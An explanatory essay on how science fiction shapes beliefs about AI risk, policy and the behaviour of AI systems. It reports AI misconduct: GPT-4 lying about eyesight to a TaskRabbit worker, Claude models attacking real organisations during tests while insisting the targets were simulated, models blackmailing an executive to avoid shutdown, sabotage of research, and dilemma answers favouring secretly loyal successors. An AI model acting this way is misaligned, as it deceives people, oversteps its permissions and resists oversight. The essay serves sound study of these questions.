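If films shape people's sense of what is realistic, they should distort it in a particular direction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people find a future plausible partly because they have seen it on a screen, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories and underestimate the probability of dull ones. He called this good-story bias. His example of a dull future is humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and with nothing to take its place. Few people would pay to watch that, but it may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots.

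Bostrom's argument implies that films may lead people to underestimate some AI risks, which partly counters the frequent suggestion by critics of AI risk that films have made people too frightened. Films need survivors, so viewers of *The Terminator* learn that machines might attack, but also that a brave person can stop one. Correcting for good-story bias therefore means giving less credence to robot wars and more to disasters with no plot. Bostrom thought the correction might even raise the total probability of catastrophe, but he gave no estimate of how strong the bias is. The same reasoning should also raise the odds of dull good futures, in which AI improves services such as postal sorting and little else changes.

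### Five likely steps

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though the break happens in every future where both events happen.

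In an example with invented figures, a plot about AI has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that can work alone for weeks | 80% | 80% |
| The company lets it into important computer systems | 80% | 64% |
| The AI pursues its task in a way that nobody intended | 80% | 51% |
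| The company's monitoring misses this | 80% | 41% |
| The damage spreads too far for anyone to undo | 80% | 33% |

If each of five steps in a story has a 0.8 probability of happening given the steps before it, the probability that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. A reader could find every step plausible, accept the ending, and be wrong about two times out of three. The probability is much lower for a novel, which may have fifty such steps.

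A sceptic can abuse the same arithmetic. Cutting the plot into ten steps and giving each an 80 per cent chance lowers its overall probability to 11 per cent, even though the actual risk has not changed. Smaller steps should each be more likely, so ten equal steps would each need a chance of about 89 per cent to give the plot the same overall probability as before.

### Many plots with one ending

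Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the chance of that one plot, but someone worried about AI usually cares about the ending. An ending can be likely even if each plot that leads to it is unlikely. If ten plots each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Similarly, a beginner's game of chess against a grandmaster could go in millions of ways, each very improbable, but the beginner loses in nearly all of them.

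Finding flaws in one scenario does not rule out the broader danger. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker also reports that one of the scenario's co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every route to extinction, so the chance of this exact ending must be far smaller, and showing that the drones are implausible would hardly change the overall estimate.

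But this reply has limits. In chess, the difference in skill explains why so many games end the same way; a list of possible games wouldn't explain it. A long list of AI disasters likewise needs a separate argument that most routes lead to disaster, because anyone can also write a long list of good outcomes. The plots may also share a premise. If they all require an AI to form its own aims, and there is a 20 per cent chance that any AI will, then the chance that at least one of them happens is at most 20 per cent, however many plots there are.

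### A devil in their own image

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) thinks that frightening stories about AI reflect the people who believe them. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, keeps improving itself, and eventually destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang says many technologists don't because they already work for something like it. He describes technology start-ups as pursuing growth single-mindedly, ignoring the side effects and hoping to wipe out their competitors. He concludes that when Silicon Valley tried to imagine a superintelligence, it came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

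Chiang was puzzled that these imaginary AIs could solve any problem but couldn't tell whether their goal was sensible. He called the missing ability insight, and said that corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using it. He thought the fears of such AIs were sincere but mistaken. He noted that distracting the public with a monster would have been convenient for technology companies, but that Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain, was complacent about AI.

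Ted Chiang said that most anxiety about technology is best understood as anxiety about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He also doubted that an AI could keep designing better versions of itself indefinitely.

Scott Alexander, who admires Chiang's fiction, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and a dangerous AI would resemble each other, since both would optimise for one thing and neglect the rest of what people value, but argued that this doesn't show that either is unreal. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. Alexander also showed how easily anyone can allege projection. One could claim that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything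 around them because he helped science departments suck money out of the humanities, but black holes exist. The theory that Chiang attributed to projection had also come from Bostrom, in Oxford, and Yudkowsky, before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to write about capitalism. That defence works for much of the essay. But Chiang also wrote that the fears of AI don't reflect a real threat, and explaining why people are afraid can't establish that. His best argument for that claim is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as easily mean a kindly genie or a recluse who proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that if a superintelligence could take any form, it would be rash to assume that most forms are safe to live with.

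Chiang's comparison may support the people he criticises. Corporations show that an organised system can pursue a narrow goal at other people's expense even when nobody inside it wishes them harm. If companies that behave this way build the most powerful AI systems, their behaviour is one reason to worry about the result.

### The captcha story

Amanda Gefter made a related case about language models in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Her main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television and in a newspaper. OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. In Harari's version, it went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight,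 and the worker helped.

Gefter calls this "wildly misleading". Scientia Mag explains that the researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit and given it a false identity and a credit card, so the model did not come up with the scheme to pursue a goal of its own. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) had already described the test as joint fiction, in which GPT-4 generated half of a story about a scheming AI while a human handler and an unwitting worker supplied the rest.

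The correction matters because Harari used the episode as proof of what AI could do on its own. The episode is still partly worrying, since the model did produce the excuse about poor eyesight and a real person believed it. Crooked Timber rejects the idea that an AI which acted out a takeover perfectly, to the very end, would have taken over. It calls the idea confused because it assumes that an imitation could go that far without becoming real. Whether a model means what it does is important to anyone judging the model, but less so to someone whose computer has been damaged.

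### Goals, incentives and tests

People who take AI risk seriously mostly don't argue from films. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reviewed the debate about superintelligence and found that nearly all the careful accounts reject the robot uprising and expect danger from indifference instead. An AI whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to hate anybody, but almost any task is easier to finish with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off. Writers on AI risk also argue that companies in a race will be tempted to skimp on caution. Neither argument relies on story elements such as a hero or an ending. Either could be wrong, but refuting it requires finding the faulty step.

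The third kind of support comes from tests, whose results can contradict what the people running them expected. But language models are trained on many stories about AI and may reproduce them, so a test that resembles a thriller could lead a model to respond as a character in one would. The most informative events of 2026 were ones that nobody had scripted.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. OpenAI had reported an escape by its own models nine days earlier. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident. In the tests, a model had to find hidden information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because somebody had set up the environment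 wrongly.

The company's investigators found that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of the task, and that their reasoning was biased, meaning they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. One model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When the investigators reran parts of the episode with stronger signs, it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it went on attacking. A third recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed it had permission, partly because that company shared a name with the fictional target.

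Anthropic found no coordination between models, no aims beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what they had done. In July it had said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Almost nothing here resembles *The Terminator*. No machine became self-aware, resented its makers or tried to save itself. Gefter's scepticism about an AI's will to survive holds up fairly well, as does the engineer Ali Hossaini's contrast between living things, which maintain themselves, and current AI systems, which he says pursue only goals that someone else has assigned. Eden's indifference fits better than malice. Asimov's Speedy is a closer fictional parallel than Skynet, because he too stays busy with an errand while behaving in a way that nobody intended.

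The incidents count against the idea that such dangers exist only in the minds of technologists. Musk's strawberry picker was invented, but these real programs kept working on a narrow task and neglected the harm to others, showing the lack of insight that Chiang had found so implausible in a clever machine. Chiang can fairly answer that people told the models to attack something and failed to isolate them properly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport similarly blames OpenAI's incident on a company so intent on building a superintelligence that it ran reckless experiments, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction. Even if he is right about the company's motives, the models could still have a fault of their own. Anthropic says that the break-ins would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but that the models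 should have behaved well even when the isolation failed.

Four incidents in unusual conditions can't show what a more capable AI would do. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has asked METR, an outside evaluator, to examine them too. Its assessment leaves out a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

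### "It sounds like a film"

Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because they have seen it in films. Eden complains that critics of AI risk often attack film plots, and that some have attributed those plots to researchers who had carefully rejected them. Newport does something similar, though milder, when he calls self-improving AI a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. An idea can be correct even if it is sixty years old and overused in fiction. His claims that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be enough are better grounds for doubt, because events can prove them right or wrong.

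In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else the idea that AI could destroy humanity. That is a good reason to check the industry's claims closely, but a claim can be true even if the companies making it have something to sell, and this idea is older than the companies.

Killer robots sell tickets, so films would include them whether or not real AI was dangerous. The existence of *The Terminator* is therefore about equally likely in a world where AI is safe and in one where it isn't, and it shouldn't change an estimate of the risk. Suppose a woman believes there is a 30 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and realises that without the films she would have said 10. She should go back to 10, not to zero as many people would be tempted to, because a bad reason for believing something isn't evidence against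 it.

A record of past forecasts would be better evidence than how a warning sounds. Bregman argues that the people who said "insane" things about AI have been right for ten years, while the reasonable-sounding sceptics have repeatedly been wrong. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. They may have different people and predictions in mind, and either could seem right by choosing examples afterwards, as admirers of science fiction can. Bregman's claim is better supported on how fast AI has improved than on catastrophe, which is a separate prediction.

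Each fictional warning has to be judged by the evidence for it. Leinster's machine that would explain how to commit a crime was a joke in 1946, but AI companies now run automatic filters to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks.

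## How has science fiction influenced the people who build and govern AI?

A story can influence the people who make decisions about AI even if it is a poor guide to the subject. It might lead someone into engineering, give an engineer something to copy, help a company justify a project or put a subject on a government's agenda. Many accounts of this influence come from people looking back years later, when they already knew how things had turned out. Contracts, memos and dated drafts are better evidence because they can show what people decided at the time and what alternatives they were considering.

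Fiction's influence on careers is especially hard to trace. A roboticist may remember Astro Boy as the start of their interest in robots, but millions of children knew Astro Boy, and nobody asks those who went into other work. To find out whether fiction leads people into AI, researchers would have to ask a large group of children what they watch and read, and then follow them into their careers.

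Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues more broadly that stories influence what researchers think their own technology can and can't do. Thais notes that the developers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, called it "superhuman", and that Demis Hassabis, the head of the company that made it, compared it to an alien playing chess. These examples show that researchers use dramatic language, but not that they got it from fiction. "Superhuman" was also accurate, because AlphaZero played better than any human.

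### A heart that worked on screen

In the film *Threshold*, shown in cinemas in September 1981, a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. The first real operation of this kind took place more than fourteen months later. Robert Jarvik, who invented the heart used in that operation, also designed the one in the film. In *The Future Is Now*, Kirby (2010) calls such a device a "diegetic prototype", meaning a technology that works in the world of the story (which film scholars call the "diegesis") and that its advocates want to build in the real world.

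According to Kirby, the film had to persuade people that they needed the artificial heart, that it was harmless and that it would work. It shows the need through a patient who waits for a donor's heart, which his body then rejects. The doctors keep assuring the young woman who receives the device that she will be the same person afterwards. When the surgeon switches it on, it whirrs and blood flows through it. A laboratory prototype often breaks down, but a device in a film works whenever the script requires it to, and the characters can treat it as an ordinary part of life.

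Kirby doesn't apply the term to every invention in a film. In *The Core*, a crew travels to the centre of the Earth, and the filmmakers made the journey look plausible without hoping that anyone would attempt it. He calls this a speculative scenario.

His most successful example is the computer in Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), which Tom Cruise's detective controls by moving his hands in the air. The film's designers had noticed John Underkoffler's doctoral work on interactive technology while touring the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they hired him as an adviser. He worked out a language of gestures, based partly on sign language and air traffic signals, and wrote a dictionary of it for the actors. He also persuaded Spielberg to include an apparent flaw. When the detective reaches out to shake someone's hand, all his data slides into a corner of the screen. The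 mishap made the machine look real and suggested that its sensors worked very well.

After the film came out, companies asked Underkoffler whether the machine was real and, if not, whether they could pay him to build it. He founded Oblong Industries, which won a development contract from the defence company Raytheon. The firm and the contract are stronger evidence of the film's influence than a recollection alone, although the claim that the film led to them is Underkoffler's own. Gesture control later did better in video games than in offices. Holding one's arms up gets tiring over a working day, which a short scene may not show.

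Filmmakers can also pay for research directly. In 1928 the director Fritz Lang hired Hermann Oberth, a rocket theorist, to advise on his film *Woman in the Moon*. Oberth needed money to build a test rocket, but he could not attract investors until he had fired one. Lang and the film company Ufa gave him money for a two-metre rocket, which they planned to launch at the premiere as a publicity stunt. He didn't finish it in time.

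In all three cases the engineers brought their ideas to the film. Jarvik's heart already existed, Underkoffler had his doctoral work, and Oberth had his theory. The films gave them publicity or money, so these cases are weak evidence for the common belief that engineers get their designs from science fiction.

The film *Her* more clearly influenced a design choice at OpenAI. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, referred to the film in May 2024 when he introduced a new ChatGPT model that could hold a spoken conversation. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI Samantha in the film, then said that Altman had asked her to be the voice of ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew a voice that many people thought resembled hers, but said that it had cast a different actor before approaching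 Johansson and had never intended a resemblance. Both sides agree that OpenAI approached her, so the film probably influenced someone's idea of how the product should sound. The model behind the voice came from years of research on language models and owed little to *Her*.

### One paper in seventy

Researchers might also acknowledge the influence of science fiction in their papers. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) looked for such acknowledgements at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, they searched 5,812 of the conference's main papers for "science fiction" and its variants, and found the words in 83, or about one in seventy.

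Of the 83 papers, 31 mentioned science fiction only trivially. In one, for example, a participant was searching the internet for science fiction books. Of the other 52, only 21 named a particular work or author. Ten of the 52 were about robots or AI.

At least one paper credits science fiction with inspiring its design. In 2008 a team devised a way to fold a large image on a screen so that distant parts of it appear together, drawing on Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which starships travel by folding space. Other researchers made lighter use of fiction. One group took the title of a paper about disobedient machines from HAL's refusal to open a door, and another remarked that companion robots were moving from science fiction into reality. Such mentions help readers see what a paper is about, but they don't show where the research came from.

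The search would have missed a paper that mentioned *The Terminator* without calling it science fiction. Researchers may also leave out a film that gave them an idea because they think citing it looks unserious. Jordan and colleagues suspect that fiction has inspired much more of this research than the papers show, and they planned to interview researchers to find out. Of the 52 papers, 37 dated from 2010 or later, but the team didn't adjust for the number of papers published each year, so fiction may not have become more popular.

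A patent could also be evidence of science fiction's influence if it cited an episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, or if the inventor's notes showed that the episode came first. A resemblance alone wouldn't be enough, because the inventor and the scriptwriter could both have started from the same existing product.

### Did technology leaders misread the stories?

In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision, supported and promoted by institutions, of a desirable future reached through technology. An engineer's private love of *Star Trek* becomes part of an imaginary only if a ministry or a group of investors plans for the same future and spends money on it. One example is the Japanese government's vision of life with AI, which Jennifer Robertson criticised as sexist.

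The historian Jill Lepore thinks that Silicon Valley has built its vision on stories it didn't understand. In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026), she argues that machines owned by corporations with unelected leaders are replacing government by consent. She accuses these leaders of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals", according to a review in Business Standard (2026).

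She explained the charge in a Scientific American interview, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. She says stories about a robot apocalypse usually skip how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Like Chiang, she thinks these stories are really about corporations, whose leaders should recognise themselves in the robots. She says these leaders prefer Heinlein and Asimov, with their rockets and robots, and have never read Octavia Butler, Le Guin or Chiang.

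*Minority Report* fits Lepore's complaint well. The film is about police who arrest people for crimes they haven't committed yet, and technology companies remember it for its computer screen. But someone who borrows a device from a film and ignores its warning hasn't necessarily misread it. A designer can understand why *Her* ends sadly and still want a computer with a pleasant voice. To show that the leaders misread the stories, Lepore would need evidence of what they thought the stories meant.

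Lepore's account of technology leaders' reading is also too simple. She calls Heinlein and Asimov libertarians, but Asimov was a liberal. Elon Musk has named his rockets' landing ships after starships in Banks's Culture novels, which describe a society without money or private companies. This is evidence against her claim about what technology leaders read, though it may support her claim about how they read it.

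Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, applies Lepore's argument to the debate about AI governance. He thinks AI companies contradict themselves in public. They say that AI is extremely dangerous but that they must build it as fast as possible, and that nobody can govern it, so the industry must regulate itself. Finn thinks this makes the present course look inevitable when it results from human choices. He also finds it hard to understand how technologists can treat *The Terminator* or even *Her* as something to aim for.

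His evidence about *The Terminator* is that AI researchers laugh nervously and joke about creating Skynet, but people who make that joke nervously have probably understood the film. Competition between companies could also explain the contradiction he describes. A company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous technology anyway may believe that everyone will be safer if it builds the technology first. This belief is convenient for the company and may be wrong, but people can hold it without having misread science fiction.

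Perhaps the best reply from inside the industry came two years before Lepore's book, in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complained that people who discuss the benefits of powerful AI often sound too much like science fiction, which makes the benefits seem unreal. He wrote mostly about disease, poverty and work instead, then ended with one of Banks's novels to illustrate the values a good future might have. Amodei used fiction deliberately and kept it separate from his forecasts, but the essay doesn't answer Lepore's political objection that nobody elected the people who are choosing this future.

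Some critics of the industry deny that we can learn much from a connection with fiction. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. He got the details wrong, since his bombs burned for days, but nuclear weapons turned out to be possible. Lepore and Finn could accept this argument, because they ask who decides what to build.

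### What Reagan asked after *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, the weekend it came out in June 1983. Kaplan (2016), a journalist and historian of cyberwar, writes that Reagan told the plot to his advisers at a White House meeting a few days later. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

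According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that led, fifteen months later, to National Security Decision Directive 145, a national policy on computer security. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington".

Papers from the time complicate that claim. An early draft of the directive survives as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), together with a CIA official's cover note dated 7 September. Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*. The official explained that a member of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than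 three months after Reagan saw the film, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The official noted that extending the draft to computers had changed its scope significantly, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

The dates fit Kaplan's account, but they would also fit a routine revision of a six-year-old policy. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), cites the rapid growth of computing and the disappearing distinction between computers and telecommunications as reasons for the policy. An undated White House draft also mentions foreign spies, terrorists and criminals. It puts the head of the NSA in charge of protecting both kinds of system, so the agency had its own reasons to want a new directive.

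Congress was working on the same problem. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive. Congress's auditors later testified that the directive broadly followed the subcommittee's recommendations (GAO, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, 1985). This suggests that a similar policy might have appeared without Reagan's question. But it doesn't show what would have happened without the film, because the subcommittee's chairman had opened a September 1983 hearing with a clip from it.

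On this evidence, *WarGames* led the president to ask a question and a general to investigate it. It probably also brought computer security to senior officials' attention sooner. Whether it caused the directive depends on why the council's staff called the August meeting. A record of that decision would be better evidence than the dates or the anecdote.

Reagan also heeded only one of the film's warnings. He asked whether outsiders could break into military computers, and the directive was about protecting information. The break-in in the film is so dangerous because officials have given a computer control of the missiles, but the directive was not about how much to let computers decide.

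### Biden and the Entity

The evidence that science fiction influenced President Joe Biden is much weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that placed new requirements on the companies developing the most powerful AI systems. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the first few minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

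The Associated Press report, which Fortune (2023) published the same day, mentioned the film alongside Biden's conversations with scientists, including one about using AI to model floods. Two days later, another Fortune article said the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. Reed's remark doesn't support that, because he was describing a president who was already worried and became more so.

Biden had plenty of other reasons to act. According to The Independent, he met his science advisers twice to discuss AI and raised it at two cabinet meetings. The White House announced on 21 July 2023 that it was preparing an executive order on AI, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, and Biden may not have seen it by then. At most, the film added to his concern. Reed did not connect it with any particular requirement in the order. Reagan asked a question because of *WarGames*, but nobody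 is known to have asked one because of this film.

### Campaigners and killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have to persuade many governments over several years. Charli Carpenter, who later helped survey the public about "killer robots", studied these campaigners in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016). She interviewed leading campaigners at length and attended important campaign events, so she could compare their explanations with what she saw them do.

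Carpenter found that science fiction had not generally motivated the campaigners, but had helped them by influencing how journalists covered the campaign and by making conversation easier between groups that disagreed. For example, a diplomat and an activist who disagree about the laws of war may both have seen *RoboCop*, and can start by discussing what was wrong with the robot.

The campaigners also took advantage of new films. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote an article for its website called "RoboCop Hits the Right Messages". That May, governments met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons, as they had agreed to do months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

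Interviews may understate the influence of films, because campaigners who want governments to take them seriously have a reason to play it down. Carpenter's observations help with this, though observing meetings can't show what first made a campaigner care. The effect on journalists is easier to check, since their articles are public, and other groups have noticed it too. Hilden reports in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that early articles about the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns about the dangers of AI, kept featuring the Terminator, whether or not its staff had mentioned robots.

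## Can stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Science fiction may also influence AI systems, because it is part of the text that language models learn to predict in pretraining. If much of the writing about AI in that text describes a computer lying to avoid being switched off, a model becomes more likely to continue with a lie when a passage begins with someone about to switch off an AI. Later training can't cover every situation, and in those it covers poorly, the model may fall back on what pretraining made likely for an AI character.

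To take some invented figures, suppose later training covers 90 per cent of the situations a model meets, and the model always behaves well in those. In the other 10 per cent it falls back on pretraining and behaves badly 45 per cent of the time. Overall, it behaves badly in 4.5 per cent of situations:

0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045

A developer could reduce this to 0.9 per cent by changing the pretraining text so that the model misbehaves in only 9 per cent of the situations that later training misses. Leaving the text alone and extending later training to cover 98 per cent of situations would have the same effect. In practice, later training can partly cover a situation, but much of the disagreement about stories is over which remedy matters more.

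In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called the problem self-fulfilling misalignment, because text that predicts bad behaviour by AI would help cause that behaviour. A research paper about AI systems that deceive their developers could have the same effect as a novel.

### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by comparing four versions of a model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is far fewer than a leading model has. The first was trained on ordinary internet text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one version's documents, AIs in difficult situations chose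 a misaligned action, and in the other's they chose an aligned one.

The researchers then gave each version thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. One dilemma, based on a passage in the scenario AI 2027, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can have the successor adopt the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

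These are the percentages of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers had trained the models further to be assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
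| Ordinary, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no similar examples to learn from. The bad examples did surprisingly little harm. They totaled about 5.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly the text of 40,000 novels, but misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points on the matched questions and not at all on the others.

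Surprisingly, after further training, the version with the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, 21 per cent against 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. But the timing of those examples matters. When they added a tenth as many bad documents right at the end of pretraining, misaligned choices rose to 73.5 per cent and were still at 43 per cent after further training.

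A model that picks the right answer in a two-choice question may not do the right thing when it controls a computer, and these models were too small to be tested on that. The team also had the resources for only one training run of each version. A model can also get a low score without the special documents. OLMo 2, an existing model of similar size trained without them, chose the misaligned answer 8 per cent of the time under the same instructions, but it differs from the four versions in many other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

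The good examples did not protect against bad training later on. After the researchers trained all four versions on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, each began giving extreme answers to unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the version with the good examples recommended "absolute censorship".

### Blackmail at an invented company

The claim that science fiction taught an AI to misbehave became widely known through a different test, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The company gave AI models control of email at an invented firm. A model could learn from the messages that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per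 cent.

In another version, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI can cancel the call to emergency services. In *Claude is HAL*, Joseph Reagle points out how much this resembles *2001* and jokes that Anthropic should have named the executive Dave, after the astronaut HAL locks out of the ship.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, considers three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations in which it had no tools, whereas in the test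 it could send emails by itself. Further safety training also kept reducing the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

In a related test, Claude had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude. The researchers think a different name weakened the link with the character they had trained. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rate was still quite high under Claude's own name.

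They then tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. They used a model to write stories about a superintelligent AI that followed Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. The stories came to 14 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, and were not specifically about blackmail. A model trained on the stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations.

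In later experiments, the researchers used about 12,000 stories that narrated an AI's reasons and feelings, often in ordinary but difficult conversations. The characters set boundaries and stayed calm under criticism. Adding these stories to other training documents cut the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a large collection that combined stories and documents about the constitution, so that fall can't be attributed to the stories alone.

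Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered. They suspect the characters' psychological health helped but accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

### Did science fiction cause it?

The news reports made a stronger claim than the experiments support. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news articles, forum posts and essays about AI risk. Leistner (2026), a report for Euronews, changed this to "fictional stories online", and Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), mentioned only science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues did write that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction, but this was an inference. They never trained a model without science fiction to see whether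 it still resorted to blackmail.

Showing that good stories reduce blackmail doesn't show that bad stories caused it. The same researchers also found a remedy without stories, which was to train Claude on conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and gets thoughtful advice. It took only three million tokens of these conversations to bring misbehaviour close to zero. The reasoning in the headlines would also imply that a lack of such advice in the training data caused the blackmail.

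The advice worked partly because it gave reasons. When the researchers trained Claude on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also discussed its values. The stories also gave the characters' reasons, so the explanations may have mattered more than the fiction.

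Tice and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of science fiction either. Their filter removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. It also removed documents in which a word like "robot" appeared alongside one like "dangerous", and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. It removed, for example, a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent therefore came from removing nearly all discussion of AI, along with some text that had little to do with it.

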